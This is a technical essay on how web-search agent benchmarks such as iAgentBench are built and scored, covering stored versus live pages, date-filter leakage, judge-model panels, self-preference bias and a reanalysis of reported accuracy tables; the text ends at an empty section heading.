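Bosse and colleagues ran 11 models on the live web and on stored pages. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.385 with the live web and 0.354 with stored pages. Nine models did worse with stored pages. The largest drop was from 0.48 to 0.39, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of about 0.92, but Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to a tie for first. With 89 tasks and two runs per task, some of these changes are probably due to chance.

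GPT-5 scored 59.9% on BrowseComp-Plus using Google. On the fixed corpus, it scored 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Changing the search program changed the score by 14 points on the same pages, which is more than the gap between Google and either program.

Gaps in the stored pages can therefore make a test harder or easier. No agent can find the answer by searching if a key page is missing, but agents have one less chance to go wrong if a misleading page is missing. Bosse and colleagues think it is harder to avoid leaving out misleading pages, because designers can predict the route to the right answer more easily than the many routes to wrong ones.

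Wildman and colleagues report that forecasting results with stored pages can be comparable to those from live forecasts, and FutureSearch says the two methods rank systems similarly. Stored pages seem good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but they are less reliable for predicting a system's score on the live web or for ranking systems with similar scores.

### Whether the slice is what a searcher would read

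Dammu and colleagues justify collecting a small slice of the web by arguing that someone can often answer a question by reading only the first few pages of search results. This is plausible for a person in a hurry, but agents often read much more. In Liptay and colleagues' tests, a typical agent saw 50 to 300 search snippets and read 5 to 20 pages in full. GPT-5 ran more than 20 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus. Those tasks are harder than most questions about the news, so agents may read less for iAgentBench.

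The tested system also starts its search from the final question alone, while iAgentBench collects pages for the seed query. In the port example, the pages came from a search for "dock strike port closure". A system asked which government decision led to the strike might search for "port strike union demands". It could find the union's full list of grievances but miss the three articles about the fuel subsidy.

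The search engine used to build the test influences both the evidence and the answer key. If it ranks national business papers above local ones in a search about a strike, the question and the key will both reflect the business papers' account. A system using the same engine is likely to find that account, while a system using another engine may find a different one. Part of the difference in their scores would then come from how closely each system's engine matches the original.

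Designers could measure this by searching for the final question on several engines and checking how often the results still support the answer key. CRAG's check of its stored pages is a simple version of this test. If the answer turns up on only one engine, the question is a poor test of how well systems search in general.

### Correct answers outside the slice

A system can also find good evidence that the designers never saw. iAgentBench's judge models must reject any question with more than one good answer, but they judge only from the evidence supplied with it. Suppose a page outside the slice reports that the dockworkers walked out mainly over a new law on port contracts. "The law on port contracts" might then be as good an answer as "the cut to the fuel subsidy", or a better one. The judges could not use that page to reject the question, and the scorer would mark the new answer wrong.

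Researchers who evaluate search engines have a similar problem, called pooling bias. They can't read every document in a large collection, so they usually judge only a pool of documents that existing systems ranked highly and count the rest as irrelevant. A new search engine that finds useful documents outside the pool gets no credit for them.

For example, suppose a collection has ten useful documents for a question, but only six are labelled as useful. System A finds five of the labelled ones, and system B finds three labelled and all four unlabelled ones. B has found seven useful documents to A's five. But the usual measure, recall, counts only labelled documents:

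$$\text{Recall}_A = \frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%, \qquad \text{Recall}_B = \frac{3}{6} = 50\%$$

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that BrowseComp-Plus may have unlabelled evidence of this kind. This would distort their measures of recall, but not necessarily their accuracy scores, because an agent can still reach the right answer from an unlabelled page. The problem is more serious when the answer key comes from a small pool, as in iAgentBench, because a wrong or incomplete key affects accuracy scores directly. Such a key could also penalise the most thorough agents, which are the most likely to look beyond the first results.

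One remedy in search evaluation is to judge the new documents a new system finds. Benchmark designers could do the same by having people review answers that disagree with the answer key but cite a credible page.

### What iAgentBench keeps fixed

Dammu and colleagues write that because they record the retrieved pages, the benchmark supports "controlled re-runs", which suggests that later testers could give every system the same evidence. But the main fields they list for each question include only the pages' addresses and descriptive data, identifiers for the passages used as evidence, and summaries and findings drawn from the pages, not the full text. Unless the additional files they mention contain the text, a tester would have to download the pages again, and some may have changed.

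The paper also doesn't specify whether the SearXNG search in its experiments used the seed query or the final question, or whether the models were given the saved pages or results from a new search. If they were given the saved pages, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 64.8% mostly reflects how well it used evidence known to contain the answer. If they were given new results, SearXNG may have caused some of its errors by not returning the right pages.

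Dammu's dissertation presents its methods for building dynamic benchmarks as preserving comparability between runs. That claim is much easier to defend if every run uses the same saved pages than if each run starts a new search. Testers could report results with saved pages and with new searches, which would show how much of a system's error comes from finding pages.

### Searching for the past

Designers building an edition for a period that has already ended can search with a date filter, but these filters let through a lot of later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters on Google and DuckDuckGo with about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes. They set each filter to the day the question opened and collected roughly 100 pages per question.

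About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. At least one page gave strong clues to the outcome for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one revealed the answer outright for 41% and 55%, respectively. A judge model made these ratings. The exact percentages are uncertain because the model matched human labels on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

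The leaks happened in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 had been updated with launches up to 2023. A news article from 2016 had a related-stories list that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Also, if a timeline of US-Iran conflict runs to 2025 and doesn't mention a war, a forecaster can infer that there wasn't one.

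El Lahib and colleagues then measured how leaks affected forecasts for 93 questions from 2025. The model's Brier score was 0.242 with leak-free pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with only pages that leaked strong clues or the answer. A normal search would mix leaky pages with many harmless ones, so the effect in practice is probably smaller.

A later filter on the content of the pages can remove many leaks. *OracleProto* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. A judge model found facts from after the cutoff in 137 of them, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others. Even at this rate, an agent that sees 100 results has about a 75% chance of meeting at least one leak, if leaks are spread evenly:

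$$1 - (1 - 0.0137)^{100} \approx 0.75$$

Many of those leaks may have nothing to do with the question, though.

Storing pages at the time avoids most of these problems, but RetroSearch still uses present-day rankings, so a page that became important because of a later event may rank higher than it did then. Bosse and colleagues assumed that this effect was small and did not measure it.

In a benchmark like iAgentBench, later information can make the questions cover a later stage of a story than the edition's date implies. If designers search for the dock strike six months later, for example, they may get pages about the settlement and an official inquiry. It's fine for the pages to contain the answer, because the questions aren't forecasts and the tested system is supposed to find it. iAgentBench records one time window for both choosing topics and retrieving pages, but the paper doesn't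 say whether the searches were run during that window or later with a date filter.

### Lost pages and the limits on sharing them

Pages also disappear or become impossible to download. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 of their 1,142 remaining questions, or 12%, because they couldn't download at least one of the pages o3 had cited. Some of those addresses were inventions of the model, so this isn't a measure of how quickly real pages vanish. It does show how easily a question that needs several pages can lose one. If 5% of pages disappeared independently within a year, about a third of eight-page slices would be incomplete:

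$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

Public archives can fill only some of the gaps. RetroSearch uses Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a backup. But Bosse and colleagues found that most news sites block Common Crawl's crawler, which is a serious limitation for any benchmark based on news.

Saving the full text solves this for the designers, but copyright can prevent them from sharing it. Publishers usually hold the copyright in articles that anyone can read online, and a benchmark's own licence can't give others permission to copy those articles. Chen and colleagues consider the legal and ethical risks of their corpus minimal because the pages were publicly accessible, but public access doesn't settle whether someone else may republish a page.

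FutureSearch says that the public dataset for the second *Bench to the Future* contains the questions, the outcomes and its own agent's research, and that people who want to run agents on its benchmarks have to contact the company. This keeps the stored pages usable without publishing them, but outside testers depend on the company for access. Designers who can share only web addresses could add a digital fingerprint of each page's text, so that later testers could at least tell whether a page had changed.

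### Copied and machine-written pages

Eight pages may contain far fewer than eight independent accounts, because sites reprint or rewrite news agency reports. In Bosse and colleagues' tasks on checking claims, an agent has to work out whether sources that agree reached the same conclusion separately or are repeating one another.

Reprinted articles can affect which questions get written in iAgentBench. When choosing links between two parts of a story, Dammu and colleagues favour those that the pages support repeatedly. If five sites reprint one report that blames a port strike on diesel prices, that link may appear to have five sources. A better-researched explanation that appears on only one page would rank lower.

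Pages written by AI can make this worse, because a language model can quickly produce many versions of the same story and may add its own errors. Bosse and colleagues describe a typical failure in which an agent trusts a figure from a market report that was probably generated automatically. If a model makes the same mistake while building a benchmark, the error can end up in the answer key.

Dammu and colleagues describe no step for removing copies or machine-written pages. Grouping near-identical pages before counting how many support a claim would catch verbatim reprints. Rewritten copies are harder to detect, and a designer may have to trace a claim to its original source to count the independent accounts.

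## Generating questions that need several sources

After a benchmark's program collects pages on a topic, a language model writes questions from them. Premise 5 is that answering these questions requires the collected evidence and that their answer keys are correct. A model that works from one page at a time will write questions answerable from a single page, so Dammu and colleagues first break up the pages and reorganise their contents by subject.

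### From pages to themes

A language model reads the query-conditioned corpus and extracts entities, such as people, organisations and places, together with short claims that link them. The result is the story graph for the seed query $q$:

$$G(q) = (V, E), \qquad e = (s, r, o, \mathrm{ev}) \in E$$

Here $V$ is the set of entities and $E$ is the set of claims. Each claim $e$ links a subject $s$ to an object $o$; $r$ is its wording, and $\mathrm{ev}$ points to the sentences or passages that support it. In a story graph, $r$ can be any short statement, including a causal one such as "the dockworkers walked out over the rise in diesel prices". Many other knowledge graphs allow only a fixed list of relations, such as "capital of".

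The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in networks, then groups entities that have many links to each other and few to other entities. Dammu and colleagues treat each cluster as a theme, for which the pipeline produces a summary and a list of findings, which are statements tied to the source text.

Suppose the port in the strike example is Port Calder and the eight pages yield 12 themes, including the strike, the fuel subsidy, the waiting ships and the union's leadership.

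To find the most important themes, Dammu and colleagues build a second graph with one node per theme. Its links combine the claims that cross from one theme to another. Each theme $c$ then gets an influence score:

$$I(c) = \tfrac{1}{4}z(\log(1+|c|)) + \tfrac{1}{4}z(\mathrm{PR}(c)) + \tfrac{1}{4}z(\mathrm{BC}(c)) + \tfrac{1}{4}z(\mathrm{Ev}(c))$$

- $|c|$ is the number of entities in the theme.
- $\mathrm{PR}$ is PageRank, which is high for themes with links to other well-linked themes.
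- $\mathrm{BC}$ is betweenness, a measure of how often the theme lies on the shortest path between two others.
- $\mathrm{Ev}$ is the number of separate pieces of source text that support the theme.

The function $z$ puts the four measures on the same scale by expressing each in standard deviations from the average for that topic's themes. Suppose the subsidy theme is 0.2 standard deviations below average for size and 0.4 below for evidence, but 0.6 above for PageRank and 2.0 above for betweenness. Its score is $(-0.2 - 0.4 + 0.6 + 2.0)/4 = 0.5$, which is above average despite its thin coverage because the theme connects other parts of the story.

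The themes with the highest influence are core themes, and those with the highest betweenness are bridges. For a topic with $n$ themes, the number of each is

$$k_{\text{core}} = \max\{5,\ 0.3n\}, \qquad k_{\text{bridge}} = \max\{3,\ 0.2n\}$$

Port Calder has 12 themes, so $0.3n$ is 3.6 and $0.2n$ is 2.4. Both are below the minimums, so it gets five core themes and three bridges. Any other theme is a satellite if its link to a core or bridge theme is at least as strong as the median link.

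Both minimums apply to every topic with up to 15 themes. A topic with six themes would have five core ones, so the core label excludes very few themes in small topics. Betweenness counts towards both roles, so a theme like the subsidy could qualify as both core and bridge. The paper gives no rule for this case.

### The packet and the question writer

A connector is a claim whose two entities belong to different themes. The pipeline keeps the connectors with the most support and combines a core theme with one or more bridges, usually one. If no connector links the themes, it discards the combination. Otherwise, it puts the summaries, main findings and connectors into a packet.

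The question-writing model receives only the packet. This keeps its input short and steers it towards questions about links between themes, but any mistake in the findings can pass straight into a question. In the strike example, the union's leader blames the walkout on the price of diesel. If the extraction step records this as "diesel prices caused the walkout", it turns the leader's explanation into a statement of fact.

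The model has to write one-sentence questions that sound like a real user's and have answers of about 12 tokens or fewer. It also labels each question with one of five intent patterns meant to cover common reasons for asking about an unfolding event.

| Pattern | What it asks | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | How or why something happened | Why did a cut to the fuel subsidy lead to the closure of Port Calder? | Dockworkers struck over diesel prices |
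| Connection | How two developments are related | How is the queue of ships off Port Calder connected to the price of diesel? | Dockworkers struck over its rise |
| Trigger | What led to a response | What government decision led to the closure of Port Calder in May? | The cut to the fuel subsidy |
| Consequence | What followed from something | What did the rise in diesel prices lead Port Calder's dockworkers to do? | Walk out |
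| Stake | What condition or demand ties developments together | What budget change did Port Calder's dockworkers demand before returning to work? | Restoring the fuel subsidy |

For each question, the model also lists the themes, findings and connectors that it considers necessary. The judges use this list to check the question.

### One question that passes and one that fails

Suppose the packet contains these three statements:

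- Finding from the strike theme: Port Calder closed on 12 May when its dockworkers walked out.
- Finding from the subsidy theme: Diesel prices jumped after the government cut the fuel subsidy.
- Connector: The dockworkers walked out over the rise in diesel prices.

The trigger question in the table, "What government decision led to the closure of Port Calder in May?", should pass. Without the strike finding, nothing mentions the closure. Without the subsidy finding, the closure can be traced back only to diesel prices, and without the connector, nothing links the other two findings.

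The question "Which workers closed Port Calder after the government cut the fuel subsidy?" should fail. It mentions both themes, which makes it look more demanding, but the strike finding alone gives the answer, "dockworkers".

Small changes in wording can decide whether a question passes. "Which government decision led to the strike that closed the port?" would fail a separate check for clarity because it doesn't identify the port. It might also fail the necessity test. The connector already mentions the walkout, so a judge could answer from the connector and the subsidy finding without the strike theme.

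Even the question that passes is easier than the test suggests. If a judge removes the connector, the remaining evidence still names only one government decision, and the question implies that there was one. A judge following the instructions should call the question unanswerable because nothing supports the link, but a system that guessed the only candidate would answer correctly.

It would be more informative to remove the connector from the question and measure how often a model still answers correctly. *IRB* (2026), another benchmark that generates questions from a graph of its source text, includes questions with false premises. Designers could also add such questions, which a system that always names the nearest government decision would get wrong.

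### How the judges vote

Three judge models rate each question on eight criteria. Two are the necessity tests, one for themes and one for connectors. The other six are whether the evidence supports the answer, whether the list of evidence is complete, and whether the question has a single objective answer, tests more than names, is worded naturally, and is clear without context.

A majority of the judges must accept the question. A single judge can veto it for missing evidence, a second possible answer or a drift into trivia. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad questions and the judges make their mistakes independently. The share of bad questions that gets through is then

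$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\% \ \text{(majority)}, \qquad (0.1)^3 = 0.1\% \ \text{(veto)}$$

The veto also removes more good questions than a majority vote would. If each judge wrongly objects to 10% of them, a veto loses 27% and a majority vote loses 2.8%. Dammu and colleagues accept this loss because they prefer a small set of good questions to a large one of mixed quality.

However, a judge can't veto a question for failing the necessity tests, so a question can stay in the benchmark even if one of the three judges thinks a single theme answers it. The weaker rule is an odd choice here, because needing several themes is the main thing that distinguishes iAgentBench from simpler tests.

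The calculation also assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. If all three accept the same 10% of bad questions, the veto catches none of those questions. Dammu reports that the judges come from different providers, which should help. But in discussing an earlier benchmark with a similar panel, Dammu acknowledges that a panel can't rule out a bias that all its members share.

### Sensemaking and multi-hop questions

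A multi-hop question requires a system to chain facts from several documents. For example, to answer "Where was the leader of Port Calder's dockworkers' union born?", a system might find the leader's name in one article and the birthplace in another. Dammu and colleagues argue that many such questions only test whether a system can follow a path and join snippets.

Dammu and colleagues want to test sensemaking. The researchers who developed GraphRAG, a method for answering questions with a graph of the source text, used the term for questions that require a summary of a whole collection. Dammu and colleagues apply it to the smaller set of pages that a search returns. The dissertation compares the task to that of an analyst who reads several articles about an unfolding event and gives a short answer that depends on how the articles' themes relate.

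The trigger question about Port Calder isn't clearly on the sensemaking side of this boundary. A system can follow a chain of three links, from the closure to the walkout, then to diesel prices, then to the subsidy. The links are causes rather than facts about a person, and the system has to choose which of many possible links to follow, but a difficult multi-hop question can require that too.

The connection question is more plausibly about sensemaking, because its answer is the relationship between the two ends of a chain. But the question names both ends, so a system could find the answer by searching for a path between them.

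The rules that make answers easy to score also exclude much of an analyst's work. In a port strike, for example, the union might blame diesel prices while managers blame a dispute over shifts. An analyst would have to weigh the two accounts, but iAgentBench rejects questions whose answers depend on perspective. If the packet contains only one side's account, the question may still be accepted, with that account as the correct answer.

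iAgentBench therefore seems closer to a multi-hop benchmark with news topics and causal links than to a direct test of sensemaking. It is still useful because people do ask causal questions, such as why ports close. A stronger test would give a system conflicting sources and grade how well it explains and weighs the disagreement, but the answers would be much harder to score.

### What the necessity test leaves unchecked

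Each judge receives only the findings and connectors cited for a question, not the whole slice. Removing a cited finding doesn't remove the same information from the pages.

Suppose the union leader says in the interview, "We closed Port Calder in May because diesel has doubled since the government cut the subsidy." This sentence answers the trigger question. But themes are groups of entities, not pages, so the Leiden algorithm could place the subsidy and the walkout in different themes. The judges would then find that the question needs two themes, and it would enter the benchmark as one that needs several sources. This may be fairly common, because news articles often include a paragraph of background.

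Dammu's dissertation sets a stronger requirement, that "no single passage in the retrieval slice contains the full answer". It presents the pipeline as built around this constraint but describes no step that tests for it.

The released data link each finding and connector to its source text, so an auditor should be able to start by counting the pages that a question's evidence comes from. If all of it comes from one page, that page is enough to answer the question.

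A question written from several pages may still need only one, because another page in the slice may contain the whole answer. The auditor could give a strong model the question with one page at a time, then with no pages. If the model answers correctly with a particular page but can't answer with no pages, the question needs only that page. Running the same check on passages instead of pages would test the dissertation's requirement exactly.

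The auditor would have to repeat each attempt to avoid counting lucky guesses. If a model had a 10% chance of guessing the answer from an irrelevant page, at least one of eight pages would appear sufficient 57% of the time:

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

Requiring three correct answers in a row from the same page would cut the chance of passing by guessing to about 0.8%, if the guesses were independent. For 500 questions with eight pages each, this would take at most 12,000 runs with a single page and 1,500 with no page.

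The auditor could also extend the necessity test to the whole slice by removing every page that supports the subsidy theme and letting the model read the rest. If the model still answered correctly from the remaining pages, the removed pages would not have been necessary.

If one page can answer a question, a correct answer doesn't show that a system combined several sources. The question may still be worth asking, since finding the right page, such as the article that explains a strike, is a useful skill.

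### Whether the answer keys are correct

Dammu and colleagues report no human check of their questions. They argue that the judges have a narrow task, which is to decide whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the question depends on that evidence, not whether the question is interesting or important. They cite research in which language models matched or outperformed crowd workers on objective tasks of this kind. The benchmark also includes each judge's decisions and reasons, so outsiders can look for mistakes.

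This is a reasonable defence of the judges' work, but it doesn't cover mistakes in the evidence they receive. They compare the answer with findings and connectors that a model extracted, not with the original pages. If the extraction step records the union leader's opinion as fact, all three judges can follow their instructions and still approve a bad answer key.

Other automated pipelines do produce low error rates. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) generated multiple-choice questions from textbooks. Their pipeline works out the solution steps before it writes the question, whereas iAgentBench's model writes the question and answer together. Experts solved a random sample from each of three question sets, spending an average of about 24 minutes per problem. Three of the 100 machine-learning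 questions had wrong answer keys, but none of the 80 corporate finance or 22 personal finance questions did.

These samples are small, so the true error rate could still be almost 4% with no errors in 80 questions, and about 13% with none in 22. Even so, the results compare well with the estimates Islam and colleagues cite for older benchmarks, 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU.

The result may not carry over to news questions. Textbooks are much more consistent than early reports of a strike, and the verifying model in this pipeline was given the chapter text. iAgentBench's judges would be in a similar position if they were also given the passages behind each finding. That would be a fairly small change, because iAgentBench's pipeline already records where those passages are.

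Islam and colleagues also did a quick check for wrong answer keys. They reviewed the 88 questions on which at least one of two strong models was marked wrong, since a strong model may be right when the key is wrong. Only two of the keys were wrong. The same method would suit iAgentBench, where a person could read the source pages for each question on which several strong systems give the same answer and it differs from the key.

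### Models that do well on their own questions

The choice of question-writing model can also affect which system scores highest. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate tests and then take them. To adjust for test difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. They then compared each model's ratio on its own test with its ratio on a human-written test.

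On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on the models' own mathematics tests and 0.058 higher on their own language-understanding tests. If the reference models averaged 60%, those gaps would equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues then separated three causes of the bias. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of it in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and gets credit for it. The choice of subject matter and the wording style accounted for the rest.

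iAgentBench should have less of this bias because its answers come from web pages instead of a model's own reasoning. It could still arise when a page is ambiguous, since a tested model may misread the page in the same way as a related model did during extraction. Dammu and colleagues don't name the models that wrote and judged the questions, so readers can't tell whether any of the four tested systems had this advantage.

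The bias can be larger when the same model also does the grading. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation into English from four languages with relatively little online text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a test and graded all three models' translations. Averaged over the languages, each model ranked itself first.

When the models wrote the texts and an independent program graded the translations, each model ranked only 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own test, on average. When the same model wrote the texts and graded the translations, the advantage was 0.26 to 0.55 places. It was smaller in languages where the models write more varied text, so it is probably weaker for English news. iAgentBench also scores short answers against a key, which leaves less room for grader bias toward a familiar style.

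A related risk arises if the question writer is also one of the judges. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to prefer their own answer when it is wrong. Having the model reason at length before giving its verdict reduced this bias. iAgentBench's prompt puts each verdict before its one- or two-sentence reason. Reversing that order would be easy, although it matters less for models that already reason before answering.

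Using several models to write the questions would also help. Yuan and colleagues had models paraphrase each other's questions and reconsider their answer keys in light of the other models' answers. They then combined the resulting tests, giving less weight to those whose results disagreed with the combined test. Together, these steps raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

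### Whether generated and human-written tests agree

A generated test could have correct answer keys and still rank systems differently from a human-written test. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compares the rankings from both kinds of test on four datasets using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The rankings agreed moderately to well when the systems differed in how much text they retrieved, but generally agreed less when the systems used different language models to write the answers.

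The weaker agreement matters more for iAgentBench because it mainly compares language models. The systems also scored lower on the human-written tests, so the generated questions made the task look easier than it was.

Kucia (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 generated questions about a university faculty with 322 that students supplied in a survey. The students' questions were shorter, averaging 6.8 words compared with 15.7, and drew on fewer sources, 53 compared with 165. Search settings that worked well on the generated questions did much worse on the students' questions, and tuning on the generated set led to choosing a slower retriever.

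iAgentBench may have a similar problem because each question has to be clear on its own. Someone who has just seen the news might type "why is the port shut", but the judges should reject this for not naming the port. The longer version is easier to score, and it also gives the system better search terms. Designers could ask people to write their own questions about the same topics and check whether the systems finish in the same order.

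### Questions from a changing database

Another way to get reliable keys is to generate questions from structured data. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) uses Wikidata, a public database in which each fact is a triple, such as "ICLR 2026, country, Brazil". A program compares two versions of the database from different dates and collects the facts that are new or have changed. After removing unclear entries and uninformative relations, it writes questions at three levels:

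- Level 1 asks for a single fact, such as the country that will host the ICLR 2026 conference.
- Level 2 combines conditions that only one entity meets, such as the footballer who has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr.
- Level 3 makes a condition vaguer and adds another step, for example by replacing Al Nassr with "a Saudi Arabian club" and adding Manchester United.

The program runs each question as a database query and keeps it only if the query returns exactly one answer. Five PhD researchers also reviewed the facts and reasoning behind all 600 questions. Half of the questions come from changes between September and December 2021, and half from changes between May and August 2025.

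This gives more reliable answer keys than a panel of judge models, because a query either returns exactly one result or it doesn't. But it only shows that the answer is unique in Wikidata. If the database doesn't record that a second footballer played for the same clubs, the query will miss him. A new entry may also describe an old fact, such as the birthplace of a painter who died a century ago.

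Questions built from Wikidata are also narrower. Wikidata could supply the country where Port Calder lies or the name of the union's leader, but it probably wouldn't record why the dockworkers walked out. iAgentBench can include questions about the cause because its graph allows any short claim, but this also means that no database query can confirm the answer.

The table shows the percentage of exact matches for four small models, averaged over the three levels with equal weight. In the RAG set-up, the model reads up to three retrieved passages. Search-R1 is a version of the model trained to search repeatedly while it reasons.

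| Model | No search, 2021 | No search, 2025 | RAG, 2021 | RAG, 2025 | Search-R1, 2021 | Search-R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 13.2 | 44.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.7 | 2.8 | 36.3 | 16.1 | 38.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 | 6.1 | 40.3 | 22.4 | 51.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9 | 7.0 | 52.8 | 26.6 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The low 2025 scores without search suggest that few of the newer answers were in the models' memory or easy to guess. But memory can't fully explain the difference between the two sets. If it did, searching should have narrowed the gap, but for the largest model the gap grew from 13.9 points without search to 26.4 points with Search-R1.

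Search-R1 added fewer percentage points on the 2025 questions than on the 2021 ones for all four models. For the largest model, the gain was 21.4 points in 2025 and 33.9 in 2021. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* describes the benefit of search as much larger on the 2025 questions, which is true only relative to the very low scores without search.

One likely reason is that fewer web pages cover recent additions to the database. The 2025 results by level support this. With Search-R1, the largest model correctly answered 29.3% of the single-fact questions and 38.0% of those with several conditions. The benchmark's designers suggest that single-fact questions often concern obscure entities, while extra conditions give a search engine more information to use. A question that needs more facts can therefore be easier to answer by searching, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty.

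## What the scores say about finding and using evidence

Dammu and colleagues tested four models on iAgentBench and two static benchmarks, SimpleQA and HotpotQA. They drew 500 questions at random from each benchmark and had every model answer them with no documents, then with the first page of SearXNG results, and finally with Reflexion, the self-review method. According to Dammu, Reflexion worked on the same retrieved pages, so it gave a model another chance to use the evidence but not to find more.

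The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Closed-book | Search results | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 | 74.0 | 71.6 |
| | LLaMA 4 Maverick | 17.4 | 65.7 | 82.6 |
| | Mistral Large 3 | 19.6 | 73.0 | 82.0 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 9.2 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4 | 70.0 | 79.0 |
| | LLaMA 4 Maverick | 45.6 | 53.7 | 75.8 |
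| | Mistral Large 3 | 50.0 | 65.4 | 72.0 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 42.0 | 54.8 | 69.4 |
| iAgentBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 |
| | LLaMA 4 Maverick | 35.6 | 53.2 | 62.8 |
| | Mistral Large 3 | 48.6 | 63.8 | 56.4 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 59.2 | 57.0 |

Two of LLaMA's scores, 65.7% and 53.7%, can't come from exactly 500 questions, because they would require 328.5 and 268.5 correct answers. Some questions were probably missing from those runs.

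Dammu and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps on all three benchmarks but isn't enough on iAgentBench, because models still have to combine information from several themes. Dammu's dissertation makes the stronger claim that the gap remaining after retrieval is largest on iAgentBench, and that retrieval helps less there than on HotpotQA.

The table gives little support for either comparison. With search results, the four models averaged 60.3% on iAgentBench and 61.0% on HotpotQA, and Gemma scored higher on iAgentBench than on HotpotQA. Search results raised scores by an average of 13.8 points on iAgentBench and 12.2 on HotpotQA.

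### Correct answers without a search

Claude answered 58.4% of the iAgentBench questions correctly without documents, and search results added only 6.4 points. As many as nine in ten of its correct answers with search may not have needed it. On SimpleQA, scores without documents were only 9 to 24%, but low scores were expected because OpenAI chose questions that GPT-4 models got wrong.

The high closed-book scores on iAgentBench have at least three possible explanations. The models may have learned the facts during training, they may have guessed the answers from the wording of the questions, or the grader may have accepted vague answers.

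Each released question includes its time window, so a tester could compare a model's closed-book scores on topics from before and after the model's release. If the scores were similar, memory of the events probably wouldn't explain them, although the model might still be using older facts. The tester could also replace the real names in a question with invented ones. A model knows nothing about an invented port, for example, so it could only get the original answer by guessing from the wording.

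Lenient grading needs a different check. All three benchmarks used SimpleQA's grading procedure, so leniency alone can't explain why closed-book scores were so much higher on iAgentBench than on SimpleQA. But each SimpleQA question has a single, indisputable answer, while some iAgentBench questions ask how or why something happened, and a grader might accept a vague answer to those, such as "economic pressure" as the cause of a strike over diesel prices. Testers could give the grader deliberately vague or wrong answers and count how many it accepts, then have people regrade a sample of the models' closed-book answers. Comparing scores across the five intent patterns would also help, since "why" questions leave more room for vague answers than questions about a particular decision.

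News topics can produce questions that models rarely answer unaided. *LiveBrowseComp* also takes some of its topics from GDELT, but it discards widely covered events and requires at least one fact from the previous 90 days. All the models tested scored below 2% closed-book. The comparison with iAgentBench is imperfect because people wrote LiveBrowseComp's questions as long puzzles and GDELT was only one of its six sources. Still, it suggests that iAgentBench's closed-book scores of 36 to 58% result from its design choices.

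### The share of errors that retrieval removes

A model that starts at 58% has less room to improve than one that starts at 9%. A fairer measure than the raw gain is the share of closed-book errors that retrieval removes:

$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{RAG}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{closed}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{closed}}}$$

This is $0.064/0.416$, or about 15%, for Claude on iAgentBench, and between 27 and 30% for the other three models. The next table averages the four models and applies the same formula to Reflexion.

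| Benchmark | Errors removed with search results (%) | Errors removed with Reflexion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 64 | 73 |
| HotpotQA | 24 | 49 |
| iAgentBench | 25 | 26 |

Models given only search results score similarly on iAgentBench and HotpotQA, a 2018 set of multi-source questions. This makes it hard to argue that iAgentBench poses a new kind of difficulty.

The Reflexion column is better evidence for Dammu and colleagues' interpretation. Rereading the same pages raised HotpotQA scores by 13 points on average, but iAgentBench scores by less than one. This may be because connecting themes is hard even on a second look, but rereading also can't help if the search results don't contain the answer or the answer key is wrong.

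Wrong answer keys would also affect the first column. If 10% of iAgentBench's keys were wrong and no model ever matched them, retrieval would have removed about 31% of the errors it could remove, not 25%. HotpotQA has wrong keys too, so adjusting the comparison would require checking both sets.

These shares are also net figures, because retrieval can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Claude's correct answers on iAgentBench rose from 292 to 324, a net gain of 32. Retrieval might have fixed 36 errors and caused 4, or it might have fixed 96, nearly half of Claude's closed-book errors, and caused 64.

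Such damage can be large. *LiveBrowseComp* reports an experiment on BrowseComp-Plus that removed every document supporting an answer but left the search tool running. Six models had averaged 26.1% closed-book, counting a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. With the stripped search tool, they averaged 6.2%. Giving up an answer that no source supports is sometimes right, but it lowers the score. If SearXNG's first page missed the evidence for some iAgentBench questions, models may have abandoned correct answers in the same way.

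### Which differences could be chance

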